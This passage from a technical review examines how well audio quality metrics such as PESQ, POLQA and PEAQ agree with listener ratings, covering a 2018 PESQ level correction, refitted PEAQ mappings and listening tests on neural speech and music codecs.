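The match between those two figures is good evidence against overfitting. The figures do not show that PESQ is more accurate than PEAQ, because ITU calculated them differently. For PESQ, it averaged the scores for each test condition, such as one codec at one error rate, which cancels out many of the errors on single recordings. It also fitted a curve between PESQ's scores and the ratings in each experiment before correlating them. This reasonably allows for panels that use the scale differently, but it also removes any constant error in the absolute scores.

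The eight unseen experiments came from telephony, like the 22 others, so they have the same blind spot as PEAQ's held-out recordings. This time, however, ITU told users where the evidence ended. The 2001 standard has three tables of test conditions, codecs and uses. Some typical entries are:

| Status in the standard | Examples |
|---|---|
| Acceptable accuracy shown | Transmission errors, packet loss with common mobile-phone codecs, background noise on the speaker's side, changes in delay |
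| Known to be inaccurate, or not intended | Listening level, echo of the speaker's own voice, the effect of delay on a conversation, silence replacing more than a quarter of the speech |
| Not yet validated | Music, several people talking at once, clipped speech, side effects of noise reduction, speech codecs below 4 kbit/s |

The entries in the middle row often follow from PESQ's design. For example, PESQ adjusts levels, so its score does not show whether a call is too quiet. It also analyzes only one direction of a call, so it cannot measure the awkward pauses that a long delay causes. PESQ might work well for the entries in the last row, but ITU had not adequately tested it on them. The standard also includes a general warning that PESQ cannot replace subjective testing.

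Neural codecs are not in any of the tables. It makes sense to treat them like the entries in the last row, which nobody had tested in 2001, and some of those entries are similar. A neural codec may well run below 4 kbit/s, and a neural decoder, like noise-removal software, can leave residues that a phone line does not produce.

PESQ can work fairly well in an untested use. Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025), in *Navigating PESQ*, compared it with listeners' ratings of software that makes dialogue clearer against music and effects, a task far from telephone networks. The wideband version's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.80 in one listening test and 0.83 in another. Both figures are lower than in ITU's benchmark, but PESQ is still useful for comparing systems of this kind.

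### An error of 0.8 points that correlations barely register

The level fault in wideband PESQ, which made scores 0.8 points too low on average, stood for more than a decade after ITU added that version in 2005. The repair that ITU (2018) published in a corrigendum (an official list of corrections) is tiny. It multiplies three coefficients of an input filter by 0.251, which turns both recordings down by 12 decibels. With PESQ's loudness exponent of 0.23, an excess of 12 decibels makes the loudness in each band about

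$$10^{\,1.2 \times 0.23} \approx 1.9$$

times too large. The differences between the two recordings grow by about the same factor. A fault like this lowers nearly every score but mostly keeps recordings in the same order, because it inflates the damage in all of them alike.

Torcoli and colleagues measured the effect on ODAQ, the open collection of rated recordings. The correction raised the scores by 0.38 points on average and by as much as 1.30 for a single recording. Yet the corrected and uncorrected scores had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, and the correction made little difference to their agreement with listeners:

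| Listening test | Measure of agreement | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue enhancement | Pearson | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Dialogue enhancement | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Dialogue separation | Pearson | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Dialogue separation | Rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The rank correlations are Kendall's, converted to a scale comparable with Pearson's. The correlations alone would give no reason to suspect a fault, but someone using PESQ to check that a service stays above 3.5 could have rejected a good service.

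The average rise of 0.38 is also less than half of ITU's 0.8. The size of the error evidently depends on the material, so adding a constant can't correct an old published score. The only fix is to run the corrected program on the original recordings.

ITU published the correction as text and left users to edit the reference program themselves, which few did. Seven years later, Torcoli and colleagues found that none of the openly available versions included the correction, and they released one that does. By then, the uncorrected version had become the usual choice in research.

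Other differences between versions are just as large. The raw scores of the original telephone-band PESQ and the uncorrected wideband scores differ by up to 1.86 points on the same recordings, with a correlation of 0.89. The most popular Python package, however, reproduces ITU's wideband program almost exactly. Torcoli and colleagues therefore urge researchers to name the version they used. If the version isn't named, a PESQ score of 3.0 in one paper and 3.4 in another might describe equally good systems.

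They also found that ITU's PESQ program accepts stereo files without warning, although PESQ is meant for single-channel sound. The program reads the left and right samples alternately, as if they formed one long recording. A voice in the centre of the stereo image is the same in both channels, so every sample occurs twice and PESQ in effect grades the voice at half speed. Even so, these scores had a Pearson correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.73 on dialogue enhancement and 0.83 on dialogue separation, compared with 0.80 and 0.83 for a proper mono mix. A fairly high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a metric is running as its designers intended, let alone that its absolute scores are right.

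### Withdrawn but still in use

In January 2024, ITU deleted the PESQ standard and three companion documents, which covered the conversion to MOS, the wideband version and advice on use. It referred users to the successor, POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis). The corrigendum came out in 2018, which Torcoli and colleagues mistakenly give as the year of the withdrawal.

Parts of the telephone industry have followed ITU's advice. *PESQ/POLQA差分調査* (2025), a comparison of the two metrics by the Japanese industry association CIAJ, describes the move from PESQ to POLQA in Japan. The phone companies NTT East and NTT West began offering home telephones over the mobile network in April 2024, and the quality requirement for that service specifies POLQA. The national standards for telephone equipment are also dropping PESQ.

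Researchers have mostly stayed with PESQ. When Torcoli and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2024, "PESQ" produced more than 4,600 results and "POLQA" little more than 100. They attribute this mainly to the many free implementations of PESQ, and also to its fairly steady performance across uses. Habit may matter as well, since a new system's score is easiest to compare with older results from the same metric.

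### What POLQA's scope covers

POLQA solves some of these problems. The ITU developed it through a competition between 2006 and 2010. It handles speech over the full range of hearing as well as telephone-band speech, and the listening tests behind it covered 11 languages and regional varieties, including Mandarin and Swiss German.

ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (2018) sets out POLQA's scope in four tables. One lists conditions POLQA is not intended for. Another lists conditions that need more investigation or for which inaccurate scores have been reported, a category that PESQ's tables lacked. A third lists what POLQA has not been validated for.

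The remaining table corresponds to PESQ's list of conditions with acceptable accuracy, but it lists only the conditions that were part of POLQA's requirements and selection tests. ITU notes that the table does not show how well POLQA performs on each condition, so POLQA may grade a listed codec poorly. ITU also repeats the warning that the metric cannot replace subjective testing.

Even a new codec of a conventional kind has required a revision of POLQA. In 2016 ITU issued a guide to problems with grading speech from EVS (Enhanced Voice Services), a codec for mobile calls. Other guides from the same month dealt with echoing rooms and with gaps inserted into speech. The third edition of the standard resolved the EVS problem two years later, according to ITU (2018). That edition also stopped discarding frequencies above 14 kHz, which extended its scope to codecs that transmit the full range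 of hearing, such as Opus and EVS.

Changes in timing, which can make a neural codec's output hard to compare with the original, get more attention than they did with PESQ. The ITU's application guide (2019) has separate entries for speech that a system stretches evenly or unevenly, with or without a change in pitch, and treats sudden jumps in delay as another case.

Neural codecs arrived too late for POLQA's competition. The related standard P.863.2, which builds on POLQA, gives an idea of the material developers had. According to a summary from GlobalSpec, a seller of technical standards, the training and selection data include the common telephone codecs, those of an older family of mobile networks, and MP3 and AAC as broadcasters use them for speech. ITU's study programme for 2022 to 2024 still listed the automatic grading of music over phone networks as a subject to investigate.

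In April 2026, ITU's status page for *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (POLQA) still listed the March 2018 edition as in force. The latest addition, from 2020, concerns telephone-band speech recorded through the air. An engineer who runs POLQA on a neural codec is therefore using a model that ITU last revised for conventional codecs, and needs a new listening test to check whether its scores still match listeners' ratings.

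## Re-tests on newer codecs and separated sources

Parametric codecs were regenerating part of the sound well before neural codecs existed. They save data by sending only a brief description of some frequencies, usually the high ones, which the decoder fills in with similar sound. HE-AAC v2 and USAC (Unified Speech and Audio Coding) both work this way and are newer than the codecs in PEAQ's listening tests. Researchers have re-tested the older metrics on these codecs and on software that separates voices or instruments from a mixture. In some of these studies, they also refitted the mapping without changing the front end, which helps to show whether the errors come from the mapping or the front end.

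### Distortions one at a time

*Comparing the effect of audio coding artifacts on objective quality measures* (Torcoli and Dick, 2018) checked 11 measures, including PEAQ, PESQ and POLQA, against ratings from an earlier listening test. In that test, 16 people graded music with five kinds of coding artifact, each at five strengths.

| Damage | What happens to the sound |
|---|---|
| Birdies | Holes in the spectrum cause a warbling noise |
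| Bandwidth limitation | The high frequencies are missing |
| Pre-echo | Noise spreads ahead of sharp sounds such as drum hits |
| Tonality mismatch | A scaled copy of the lower frequencies replaces the high ones |
| Unmasked noise | Random noise with the same spectral envelope replaces the high frequencies |

The last two imitate a parametric codec that fills in the high frequencies badly. For a single kind of damage, some tools' scores had Pearson correlations above 0.90 with the ratings, but no tool was reliable for parametric coding. Torcoli and Dick concluded that such tools are useful while developing a particular codec but can't replace listening tests, especially for comparing codecs that damage the sound in different ways.

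*Objective Measures of Perceptual Audio Quality Reviewed*, the 2021 study by Torcoli and colleagues, uses the same ratings and gives more detail. Bandwidth limitation was the easiest damage to grade. For tonality mismatch, only three measures had both a Pearson and a rank correlation above 0.80, including PEAQ's ODG and its noise-to-mask ratio. For unmasked noise, only the noise-to-mask ratio exceeded 0.80 on both.

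Unmasked noise resembles the result of a neural codec replacing one hiss with another, except that unmasked noise often replaces musical tones. How much listeners mind depends on what the noise replaced. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings by 42 listeners of similar damage to openly licensed recordings. In mixed music, replacing everything above 5 kHz with noise sounded about as good as replacing only frequencies above 10.5 kHz. Solo accordion and violin got clearly lower ratings at most strengths of damage. Dick and colleagues think the mixed music was rated higher because it had few distinct high tones to lose. A metric that only measures how much the high frequencies have changed could easily miss this difference.

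### Fourteen listening tests in two fields

The 2021 study compared many metrics with listeners' ratings from seven tests of audio coding and seven of source separation. The coding tests were the five above and two from the standardisation of USAC. Listeners rated only added noise in one of the separation tests, and overall quality in the other six.

To average a metric's correlations over several tests, Torcoli and colleagues first transformed each one:

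$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

They then averaged the $z$ values and converted the result back to a correlation. This gives high correlations more influence. For example, 0.65 and 0.95 average to 0.86 instead of 0.80. They left a test out of a metric's average if that test had been used to develop the metric.

The 2f-model had the highest average Pearson correlation in both fields, 0.90 on coding and 0.86 on separation. It later did well on neural speech codecs too. Its two PEAQ measurements, ADB and AvgModDiff1, came from audio coding, but its developers fitted the mapping from these to a MUSHRA score using ratings of separated sources. The 0.90 is therefore the better evidence that a mapping can carry over to new material. The coding average includes one weak result, a correlation of only 0.65 on tonality mismatch. PEAQ's ODG did better there, so some of the nine measurements that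 the 2f-model drops probably matter for this distortion.

PEAQ's ODG correlated well with ratings only in coding, the task it was designed for. Even there, four of PEAQ's individual measurements had higher average correlations than the ODG, which combines them with seven others. The comparison somewhat favours these four, because Torcoli and colleagues chose them for their high correlations. Still, it is a bad sign for the mapping that its output predicted ratings less well than some of its inputs.

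PEASS, a metric designed for separated sources, had a similar problem. It measures differences with PEMO-Q, another model of hearing, and uses a small neural network to turn them into scores. Its overall score correlated highly with ratings only on the recordings used to develop it. PEMO-Q's own score did significantly better across the separation tests. PEASS also has a score for interference, or sound left over from other sources. This score closely followed the ratings for bandwidth limitation, although those recordings contained no other sources. Torcoli and colleagues attribute this to the neural network, which also takes a measure of overall similarity as an input.

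PESQ and PEMO-Q had averages between 0.72 and 0.77 in both coding and source separation, which is respectable for PESQ because it was designed for telephony. A neural network trained to imitate PESQ without the original recording failed to reproduce its scores on almost all of the tests. POLQA did better on separated sources than on coding, where its 2011 version ranked above the 2014 and 2018 versions. One possible reason is that POLQA is a speech metric and five of the seven coding tests used only music. Whatever the reason, a newer metric or version is not automatically safer on unfamiliar material.

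Schmidt, Delgado and Brendel (2026), in *A Robust, Explainable, and Efficient Deep Metric for Speech and General Audio*, tested the 2f-model on four collections of speech damaged by phone and internet calls. Its correlations with listeners' ratings were only 0.53 to 0.75, even after they removed recordings with lost packets from two of the collections. The listeners had not heard the original recordings, so both the damage and the type of listening test were new to the model.

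### Refitting PEAQ's mapping

In *Can we still use PEAQ?*, Delgado and Herre tested the mapping more directly. They used the first of the USAC listening tests, in which 62 people rated 12 versions each of 27 excerpts of speech, music or both. Most versions had passed through one of three codecs at 8 to 24 kbit/s, and two were the muffled MUSHRA anchors. The best codec averaged 77 points out of 100 and the worst 37, so much of the damage was far heavier than in PEAQ's training data.

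PEAQ's Advanced Version had a Pearson correlation of only about 0.65 with these ratings. The correlation was the same for the ODG and the distortion index (DI), so the curve that converts the DI into the ODG was not the main problem. The rank correlation was about 0.70, so PEAQ also ranked many recordings in the wrong order.

To find out how much of this the mapping caused, Delgado and Herre replaced it with new ones. They fitted a flexible curve from PEAQ's measurements to the listeners' scores on a random 80% of the rated recordings, then measured the correlation on the other 20%. They repeated this 2,000 times with different random choices and averaged the results. They did the same with the old DI as the only input, to give it an equally good curve.

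| Input to the new mapping | Music | Speech | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAQ's original DI | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Changes in tonal balance (AvgLinDist) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Loudness of added sound | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Loudness of missing sound | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The three measurements above together | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| All five Advanced Version MOVs | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

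Fitting a new curve to the DI raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.65 to 0.72, equivalent to explaining about 52% of their variation. The gain was limited because rescaling the DI can't restore what was lost when the old network combined five MOVs into one number. Giving the same five MOVs new weights raised the correlation to 0.91, or 83% of the variation. One of them, AvgLinDist, predicted the ratings better alone than the DI did. The front end had evidently measured much of what these listeners heard, but much of that information was lost in the original weighting.

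The experiment does not show that a refitted mapping would work on a new codec. Because the split was random, the held-out 20% contained the same codecs and listeners as the 80%, and usually other versions of the same excerpts. PEAQ's original held-out tests had the same weakness. The correlation of 0.97 for speech shows how much information the MOVs contain about this listening test, but the correlation on a new test could be much lower.

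Part of the problem is also that PEAQ's Advanced Version always gives missing sound half weight, while no fixed weight suits both speech and music. In this test, the loudness of added sound was the best single predictor of ratings for speech but a poor one for music, where missing sound was a much better predictor. Delgado and Herre suggested adding a speech detector to choose the weights, and said PEAQ needs a better model of how loud added sound seems in music.

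Schmidt and colleagues trained a neural network on the detailed measurements behind PEAQ's MOVs, and its correlations were only 0.71 to 0.77 on ODAQ and two USAC tests. They attribute this to PEAQ's front end, which depends on the exact shape of the waveform, and say that better training can't overcome it. However, the 2f-model uses the same front end and had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 on the same three tests in their own comparison, so the front end can't explain the whole shortfall. It does limit the handling of timing changes, which is why Schmidt and colleagues left out the recordings with lost packets.

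### Weights that depend on the sound

Delgado and Herre (2024), in *Towards Improved Objective Perceptual Audio Quality Assessment*, later built a new mapping that learns how much each distortion matters in a given sound. It keeps PEAQ's measurements and first converts each one separately to a 0–100 quality scale, with curves fitted to recordings that have only one kind of damage. It then combines the results in a weighted sum, and most of the weights change with the sound. They depend on three estimates:

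- how likely the sound is to be speech;
- how strongly a disturbance stands out as a separate sound;
- how much the music around it varies, since a disturbance is harder to notice in busy music.

To set the weights, Delgado and Herre went back to the first USAC test. For each excerpt, they calculated how well each measurement followed the ratings across codecs, then checked whether any of the three estimates predicted this. The likelihood of speech correlated at −0.92 with the usefulness of the tonal-balance measurement and at 0.80 with that of the added-loudness measurement. This means that changes in tonal balance matter less in speech, and added noise matters more. The result agrees with their first experiment but doesn't confirm it independently, because both use the same ratings.

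They compared the extended metric with PEAQ's original DI on seven other listening tests.

| Listening test | Average rating | PEAQ's DI | Extended PEAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU test of small impairments | −0.5 (ODG scale) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Low-delay codecs, 32–64 kbit/s | 81.7 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| MPEG-H, 256–1,200 kbit/s | 80.5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| USAC test 3, 32–96 kbit/s | 73.7 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Low-delay codecs, 24–32 kbit/s | 67.9 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
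| USAC test 2, 16–24 kbit/s | 57.1 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Separated sources | 35.1 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Mean correlation | | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The original DI mostly did about as well as the extension where quality was generally high. It failed on the tests with lower ratings, as expected of a mapping fitted mostly to faint damage. But codecs at low bit rates also rely more on parametric methods, so these results can't separate an input shift (heavier damage) from a relation shift (a new kind of damage).

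In the same study, Delgado and Herre also trained an ordinary neural network, with the same design as PEAQ's, on the first USAC test. Its correlation there was 0.90, but on the low-delay codecs at 24–32 kbit/s it was 0.42, well below the 0.61 of PEAQ's original DI. The original DI also did better on the other two tests in this comparison. A new mapping can therefore fit one listening test very well and still predict other tests less well than the mapping it replaces. The extension avoided this, probably because its structure makes it less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data. The 2f-model, with only two inputs, also has little capacity to fit such patterns.

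The extension has no model of where sounds seem to come from, which helps explain its 0.63 on USAC test 2, where the codecs rebuilt much of the stereo image from a short description. It also exaggerated the damage from HE-AAC v2 on a few excerpts. One of its weights has the wrong sign, so louder added noise can sometimes raise the score. Delgado and Herre think this offsets an overly harsh penalty elsewhere in the formula, mainly for badly damaged speech. USAC test 3 isn't a fully independent check of the extension, since it has the same excerpts and types of codec as the test used to set the weights.

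### Narrow ranges, mixed processing and absolute scores

Most of these correlations come from tests with recordings from poor to excellent, which makes high values easier to reach. Suppose a metric's score equals the listeners' rating plus a random error. If the ratings have standard deviation $\sigma_y$ and the errors $\sigma_e$, the expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

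If a metric's errors are 8 points and the ratings vary by 20, the correlation $r$ is 0.93. If the ratings vary by only 5 points, the same errors reduce $r$ to 0.53. Torcoli and colleagues warn against applying their results to small impairments without further research, and someone choosing between two good codecs is usually comparing small impairments.

Mixing types of processing can also lower the correlation between metrics and listeners' scores. In *Exploring Perceptual Audio Quality Measurement on Stereo Processing Using the Open Dataset*, Delgado, Dick and colleagues (2025) added noise or spectral holes to music and dialogue, either in the left and right channels separately or in their sum and difference. When listeners compared versions made with only one method, many metrics had correlations above 0.8, and often above 0.9. When they compared versions from both methods side by side,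 the average correlation was 0.44. Part of the drop may come from a narrower range of quality, since the mixed trials had only two quality levels per method instead of five. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a metric's success within each family of codecs guarantees a correct ranking across families.

The correlations also don't show whether absolute scores are accurate, and Torcoli and colleagues left out root-mean-square error because the metrics use different scales. Delgado, Brendel and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Ensemble-Based Perceptual Audio Quality Assessment with Confidence Intervals*. They fitted new mappings from all 11 MOVs of PEAQ's Basic Version to more than 11,000 ratings of separated sources, then tested them on ODAQ and the three USAC tests. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.93, which supports the view that PEAQ's front end carries over from one field to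 another. The typical error was 6 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 5 on the separated sources used for fitting.

They also used the program to estimate the uncertainty in its scores. It contains 50 mappings, each fitted to a different random resample of the ratings, and they used the spread among the mappings' scores to estimate disagreement among listeners. After they adjusted the spread to match real panels, the 95% intervals should have contained the listeners' average score 95% of the time. On ODAQ and the USAC tests, the intervals contained it only 33% to 47% of the time. The program could often rank the recordings roughly correctly, but it greatly understated the uncertainty in their scores.

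All these studies also draw on a small pool of ratings. The 14 tests in the 2021 study come from only four independent sources, two per field. The USAC tests recur in nearly every later paper, and most of the researchers work at Fraunhofer IIS or its partner laboratory in Erlangen, Germany. Two papers from October 2026 with overlapping authors report different correlations for the 2f-model on USAC test 2, 0.64 and 0.79.

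Copyright is one reason for the shortage, because it often prevents researchers from sharing the recordings. *ODAQ-Collection* (Wu, Torcoli and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines several open sets into one, with 688 pairs of original and processed recordings, 17 types of processing and nearly 19,000 individual ratings. It includes the neural-codec recordings that listeners rated for Lanzendörfer and Grötschla.

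## Listening tests on neural codecs and other generated sound

A neural codec's decoder regenerates the whole sound, while the parametric codecs in these re-tests regenerate only part of it. The neural decoder's errors may not sound like errors. Those that Mack and colleagues list are inconsistent timing, invented sounds and unnatural shifts in timbre, the quality that makes a voice or instrument recognisable.

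### Good sound, wrong word

Quality tests can miss a wrong speech sound, so researchers also use the diagnostic rhyme test. The listener hears one word and picks it from a pair such as "fin" and "thin". Since guessing gives the right answer half the time, the score subtracts wrong answers ($W$) from right ones ($R$):

$$100 \times \frac{R-W}{R+W}$$

A listener with 90 right answers out of 100 scores 80, and one who only guesses scores about 0.

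In *Benchmarking Neural Speech Codec Intelligibility with SITool*, Leschanowsky, Kayyar Lakshminarayana and colleagues (2025) gave this test to 82 listeners, using 13 codec settings, eight of them neural. A neural codec at 1.5 kbit/s did slightly better than the conventional codec EVS at 8 kbit/s. Those two were the only settings that weren't significantly worse than the uncoded speech.

Quality and intelligibility can also rank codecs in opposite orders. Lechler and Wojcicki (2026), in *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, report tests of Opus, a common internet codec, and DRED, a neural extension that sends a very compact spare copy of the speech in case packets get lost. These are some of their results:

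| Codec | Bit rate (kbit/s) | Quality, clean speech (0–100) | Intelligibility, clean speech | Quality, noisy or echoing speech (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 9 | 56.2 | 89.0 | 3.3 |
| Opus | 6 | 24.0 | 86.3 | 3.0 |
| DRED | 0.96 | 62.3 | 88.1 | 2.7 |
| DRED | 0.42 | 41.1 | 80.9 | 1.8 |

On clean speech, listeners rated DRED at its lowest bit rate 17 points above Opus at 6 kbit/s, but they misidentified more words with DRED. A metric that predicted the quality ratings perfectly would therefore give the less intelligible codec the higher score. Part of the 17-point gap may come from the test itself, since this research group has used Opus at 6 kbit/s as the low anchor in other tests, and listeners learn to rate the anchor lowest.

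The ranking of codecs also depends on the input. DRED at 0.96 kbit/s sounded better than Opus at 9 kbit/s on clean speech but worse on noisy or echoing recordings. Most listening tests that compare metrics on neural codecs use clean speech, so their results may not apply to recordings with noise or echo.

### Ranking neural codecs against one another

Lanzendörfer and Grötschla ran 22 ODAQ excerpts, 11 of clean speech and 11 of speech over background sound, through six neural systems. Four were the codecs DAC, EnCodec, Mimi and SNAC. The other two, Vocos and Multi-Band Diffusion, are alternative decoders that rebuild sound from EnCodec's code. After screening, 11 listeners remained for the clean speech and 17 for the speech over background sound.

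PESQ dates from 2001, but its correlation with the average ratings was the second highest of 19 measures on clean speech (0.886) and the highest on the mixed sound (0.903). PEAQ's correlation on clean speech, 0.145, tied for the lowest. Even a plain signal-to-noise ratio, which has no model of hearing, had a correlation of 0.728.

The average scores on clean speech show how PEAQ went wrong:

| System | PEAQ (ODG) | PESQ | 2f-model |
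|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | −2.34 | 3.90 | 60.28 |
| Vocos | −3.34 | 3.04 | 54.39 |
| EnCodec | −3.42 | 2.66 | 52.53 |
| SNAC | −3.07 | 2.56 | 49.09 |
| Mimi | −3.41 | 3.27 | 46.05 |
| Multi-Band Diffusion | −3.01 | 1.82 | 33.05 |

PEAQ ranks Multi-Band Diffusion second of the six, while PESQ and the 2f-model both rank it last by a wide margin. Listeners also rated it low. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla suspect that the stereo image had audible faults because they had to code the left and right channels separately.

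PEAQ also scores five of the six systems within a narrow range, from −3.01 to −3.42. Multi-Band Diffusion leads SNAC by only 0.06, and ITU says that even a difference of 0.1 may not be significant. Its lead of 0.33 to 0.41 over the other three is harder to dismiss. The curve that converts the distortion index into the ODG doesn't explain the order, because converting the averages back gives a distortion index of about −1.2 for Multi-Band Diffusion and −1.9 for EnCodec, which is still the wrong way round.

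The 2f-model takes both its measurements from PEAQ's front end and scores Multi-Band Diffusion 13 points below the next-lowest system, so the front end did detect the damage. The most likely source of PEAQ's error is therefore the way it maps measurements to a quality score.

Bandwidth probably explains some of PEAQ's other rankings. PEAQ scores DAC and SNAC, which ran at 44,100 samples per second, above EnCodec, Mimi and Vocos. EnCodec and Mimi use 24,000 samples per second and can't reproduce anything above 12 kHz, while PEAQ measures up to 18 kHz. Clean speech has little energy above 12 kHz, so listeners may hardly notice the loss. But bandwidth can't explain the high score for Multi-Band Diffusion, which reconstructs audio from EnCodec's compressed code.

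Another possible explanation is that heavier damage can raise the network's score outside its training range. Multi-Band Diffusion's signal-to-noise ratio was only 1 decibel, so its error had about 80% as much energy as the speech. In *Evaluating the Performance of Objective Audio Quality Metrics* (Xie, Williams and Fazenda, 2025), PEAQ's Advanced Version gave oddly high scores to music with hiss at 0 to 10 decibels below the music. The Basic Version, which Lanzendörfer and Grötschla used, did not do this in the same test, so the explanation remains unproven.

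On speech with background sound, PEAQ's Pearson correlation was higher, at 0.582, but its Kendall rank correlation was −0.045. The difference comes from DAC, which listeners rated best and PEAQ scored at least 0.7 points above every other system. That gap was enough to raise the Pearson correlation, even though PEAQ ranked the remaining systems no better than chance. Someone who looked only at the Pearson figure could easily conclude that PEAQ was a passable way to choose between those systems.

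Mack and colleagues' larger study also tested only neural codecs. They ran 100 clean recordings through 17 codec settings at about 1 to 8 kbit/s and collected about seven ratings for each coded recording. PESQ's correlation with the ratings was 0.73, tied with WARP-Q for the highest among metrics without a neural network. The reference-based version of SCOREQ, a neural network trained on human ratings, reached 0.87. Measures of how closely the waveform matches the original were among the weakest, as expected when the decoder makes a new waveform.

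PESQ was weakest among the poor and middling codecs, where it gave nearly the same average score to a group whose ratings differed by about 35 points out of 100. Among the best codecs, its scores rose almost linearly with the ratings. Several no-reference metrics stop rising with the ratings among the best codecs, so Mack and colleagues recommend reference-based metrics such as SCOREQ for comparing very good codecs. For other codecs, they recommend a wider choice of metrics, including the no-reference predictor UTMOS.

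Metrics are safest for comparing versions of one codec. Lamballe, Gournay and Lefebvre (2026) had 30 people rate 24 conditions, with neural and conventional codecs, using French speech that had not been used to develop any of the codecs or metrics. They judged seven metrics by the decisions their scores would support, such as whether one codec is significantly better than another. Some metrics worked well for comparing bit rates within one technology if nothing else changed. PESQ remained usable on neural codecs, although every metric overrated or underrated some technologies.

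A codec can contain a neural network without having these problems. *Lightweight Neural Prediction for MDCT-Based Perceptual Audio Coding* (2026) describes a codec that stores the spectrum much as older ones do but uses a small network to predict the values. At about 110 kbit/s, 17 trained listeners rated it 28 points above the same codec without prediction and 11 points above a version with a simple linear predictor. The neural version also had the best signal-to-noise and noise-to-mask ratios. Metrics from the 1990s have a good chance of grading this codec correctly because the network helps to store the original sound instead of generating a replacement.

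There is less evidence on music. *Compression audio monocanal par apprentissage profond* (Muller, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Rennes, extends listening tests of neural codecs, and the comparison with metrics, to music and to mixtures of speech and music. Developers of music codecs often run their own listening panels in addition to using metrics. For example, *HE-NAC* (2026) reports scores from ViSQOL, a metric that compares spectrograms, and from a MUSHRA test in which 15 experts rated 12 music excerpts.

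### Comparing neural codecs with conventional ones

Those high correlations don't show whether PESQ treats neural and conventional codecs alike, because both of those 2025 studies tested only neural systems. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) compared three settings of each kind of codec on 40 recordings of clean English speech. Each result received about 15 ratings from people recruited online. In the main test, ratings from online listeners had a correlation of 0.95 with those of in-house experts.

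These are the Pearson correlations with the online listeners' ratings, without the minus sign for SCOREQ, whose scores fall as quality rises:

| Metric | Conventional codecs | Neural codecs | All six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| POLQA | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ViSQOL | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| NISQA | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| DNSMOS (speech signal score) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
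| SCOREQ (reference-based) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

PESQ, POLQA and ViSQOL also scored the neural codecs lower than conventional codecs that listeners rated similarly. Using PESQ to decide whether to replace a conventional codec with a neural one would therefore bias the decision towards keeping the conventional codec.

The drop in PESQ's correlation from 0.79 to 0.58 is probably real. With 120 recordings in each family, a drop that large would rarely arise by chance if the recordings were independent, though they are not quite independent because the same 40 sentences recur. POLQA's drop from 0.78 to 0.69 could more easily be due to chance. A narrower range of quality among the neural codecs could also lower a correlation, but it should have lowered SCOREQ's too, and that stayed at 0.79.

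The size and even the direction of the offset might differ for other neural codecs, because two of the three neural settings were the same product, the Webex AI Codec, at different bit rates. Cisco makes that codec and employs all three researchers, so it would benefit from the finding that older metrics underrate neural codecs. Cisco also employs most of the researchers in Mack and colleagues' study and both people who wrote the Internet Engineering Task Force draft. Lamballe and colleagues, at the Université de Sherbrooke, independently support part of the result. They too found that metrics favour some technologies over others, and that the scores become less dependable when the codecs use different sampling rates.

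Lechler and Wojcicki give the bias against neural codecs as one reason for basing their proposed tests on listeners. They think it is "too early" to include newer metrics, even SCOREQ, because researchers don't yet know which of them work across many kinds of generative model. This is reasonable, since the comparison included only three neural settings.

Absolute scores have even less support than comparisons between families. A service provider cannot use a PESQ score to judge whether a neural codec is good enough if ratings for the same score span 35 points. It is also not always clear which panel's absolute ratings a metric should match. Pia (2026), in *Design Choices and Effective Evaluation of Modern Speech and Audio Codecs*, compared a laboratory panel of 29 people with more than 30 online listeners on the same neural and conventional codecs. The two panels' ratings correlated at 0.929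 but differed by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale. Online listeners rated some codecs above the original. After Pia kept only the 14 online listeners who used enough of the scale and put known levels of noise in the right order, the average difference fell to 0.23.

### Why the figures for PESQ differ

On neural codecs, PESQ's correlation with listeners was 0.89 or 0.90 in one study, 0.73 in another and 0.58 in a third. SCOREQ's clean-speech results fall in the same order, at 0.94, 0.87 and 0.79. Since two very different metrics vary together across the studies, some of the variation must come from the listening tests.

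The correlations in the first study depend partly on Multi-Band Diffusion, which scored far below the other systems. Such an outlier makes a high correlation easier to reach, because a metric that also scores it far below the rest can correlate well with listeners even if it orders the other systems poorly. As a rough check, the published averages for the six systems give a correlation of 0.83 between PESQ and the 2f-model, which falls to 0.59 without Multi-Band Diffusion. This compares two metrics rather than a metric and a listening panel, but an outlier can raise a correlation with listeners in the same way. An outlier can also lower a correlation. PEAQ's correlation with the 2f-model is 0.30 with Multi-Band Diffusion and 0.74 without it.

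The number of recordings also matters. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla used 11 excerpts per system. When Mack and colleagues increased their sample from 10 recordings to 20 or 30, SCOREQ's average for some codecs still jumped.

Having fewer listeners adds random error to the average ratings, which lowers every metric's correlation. If individual ratings scatter around a recording's true quality with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and true quality varies between recordings by $\sigma_y$, a panel of $n$ people reduces a true correlation $r$ to

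$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_v^2/n}}$$

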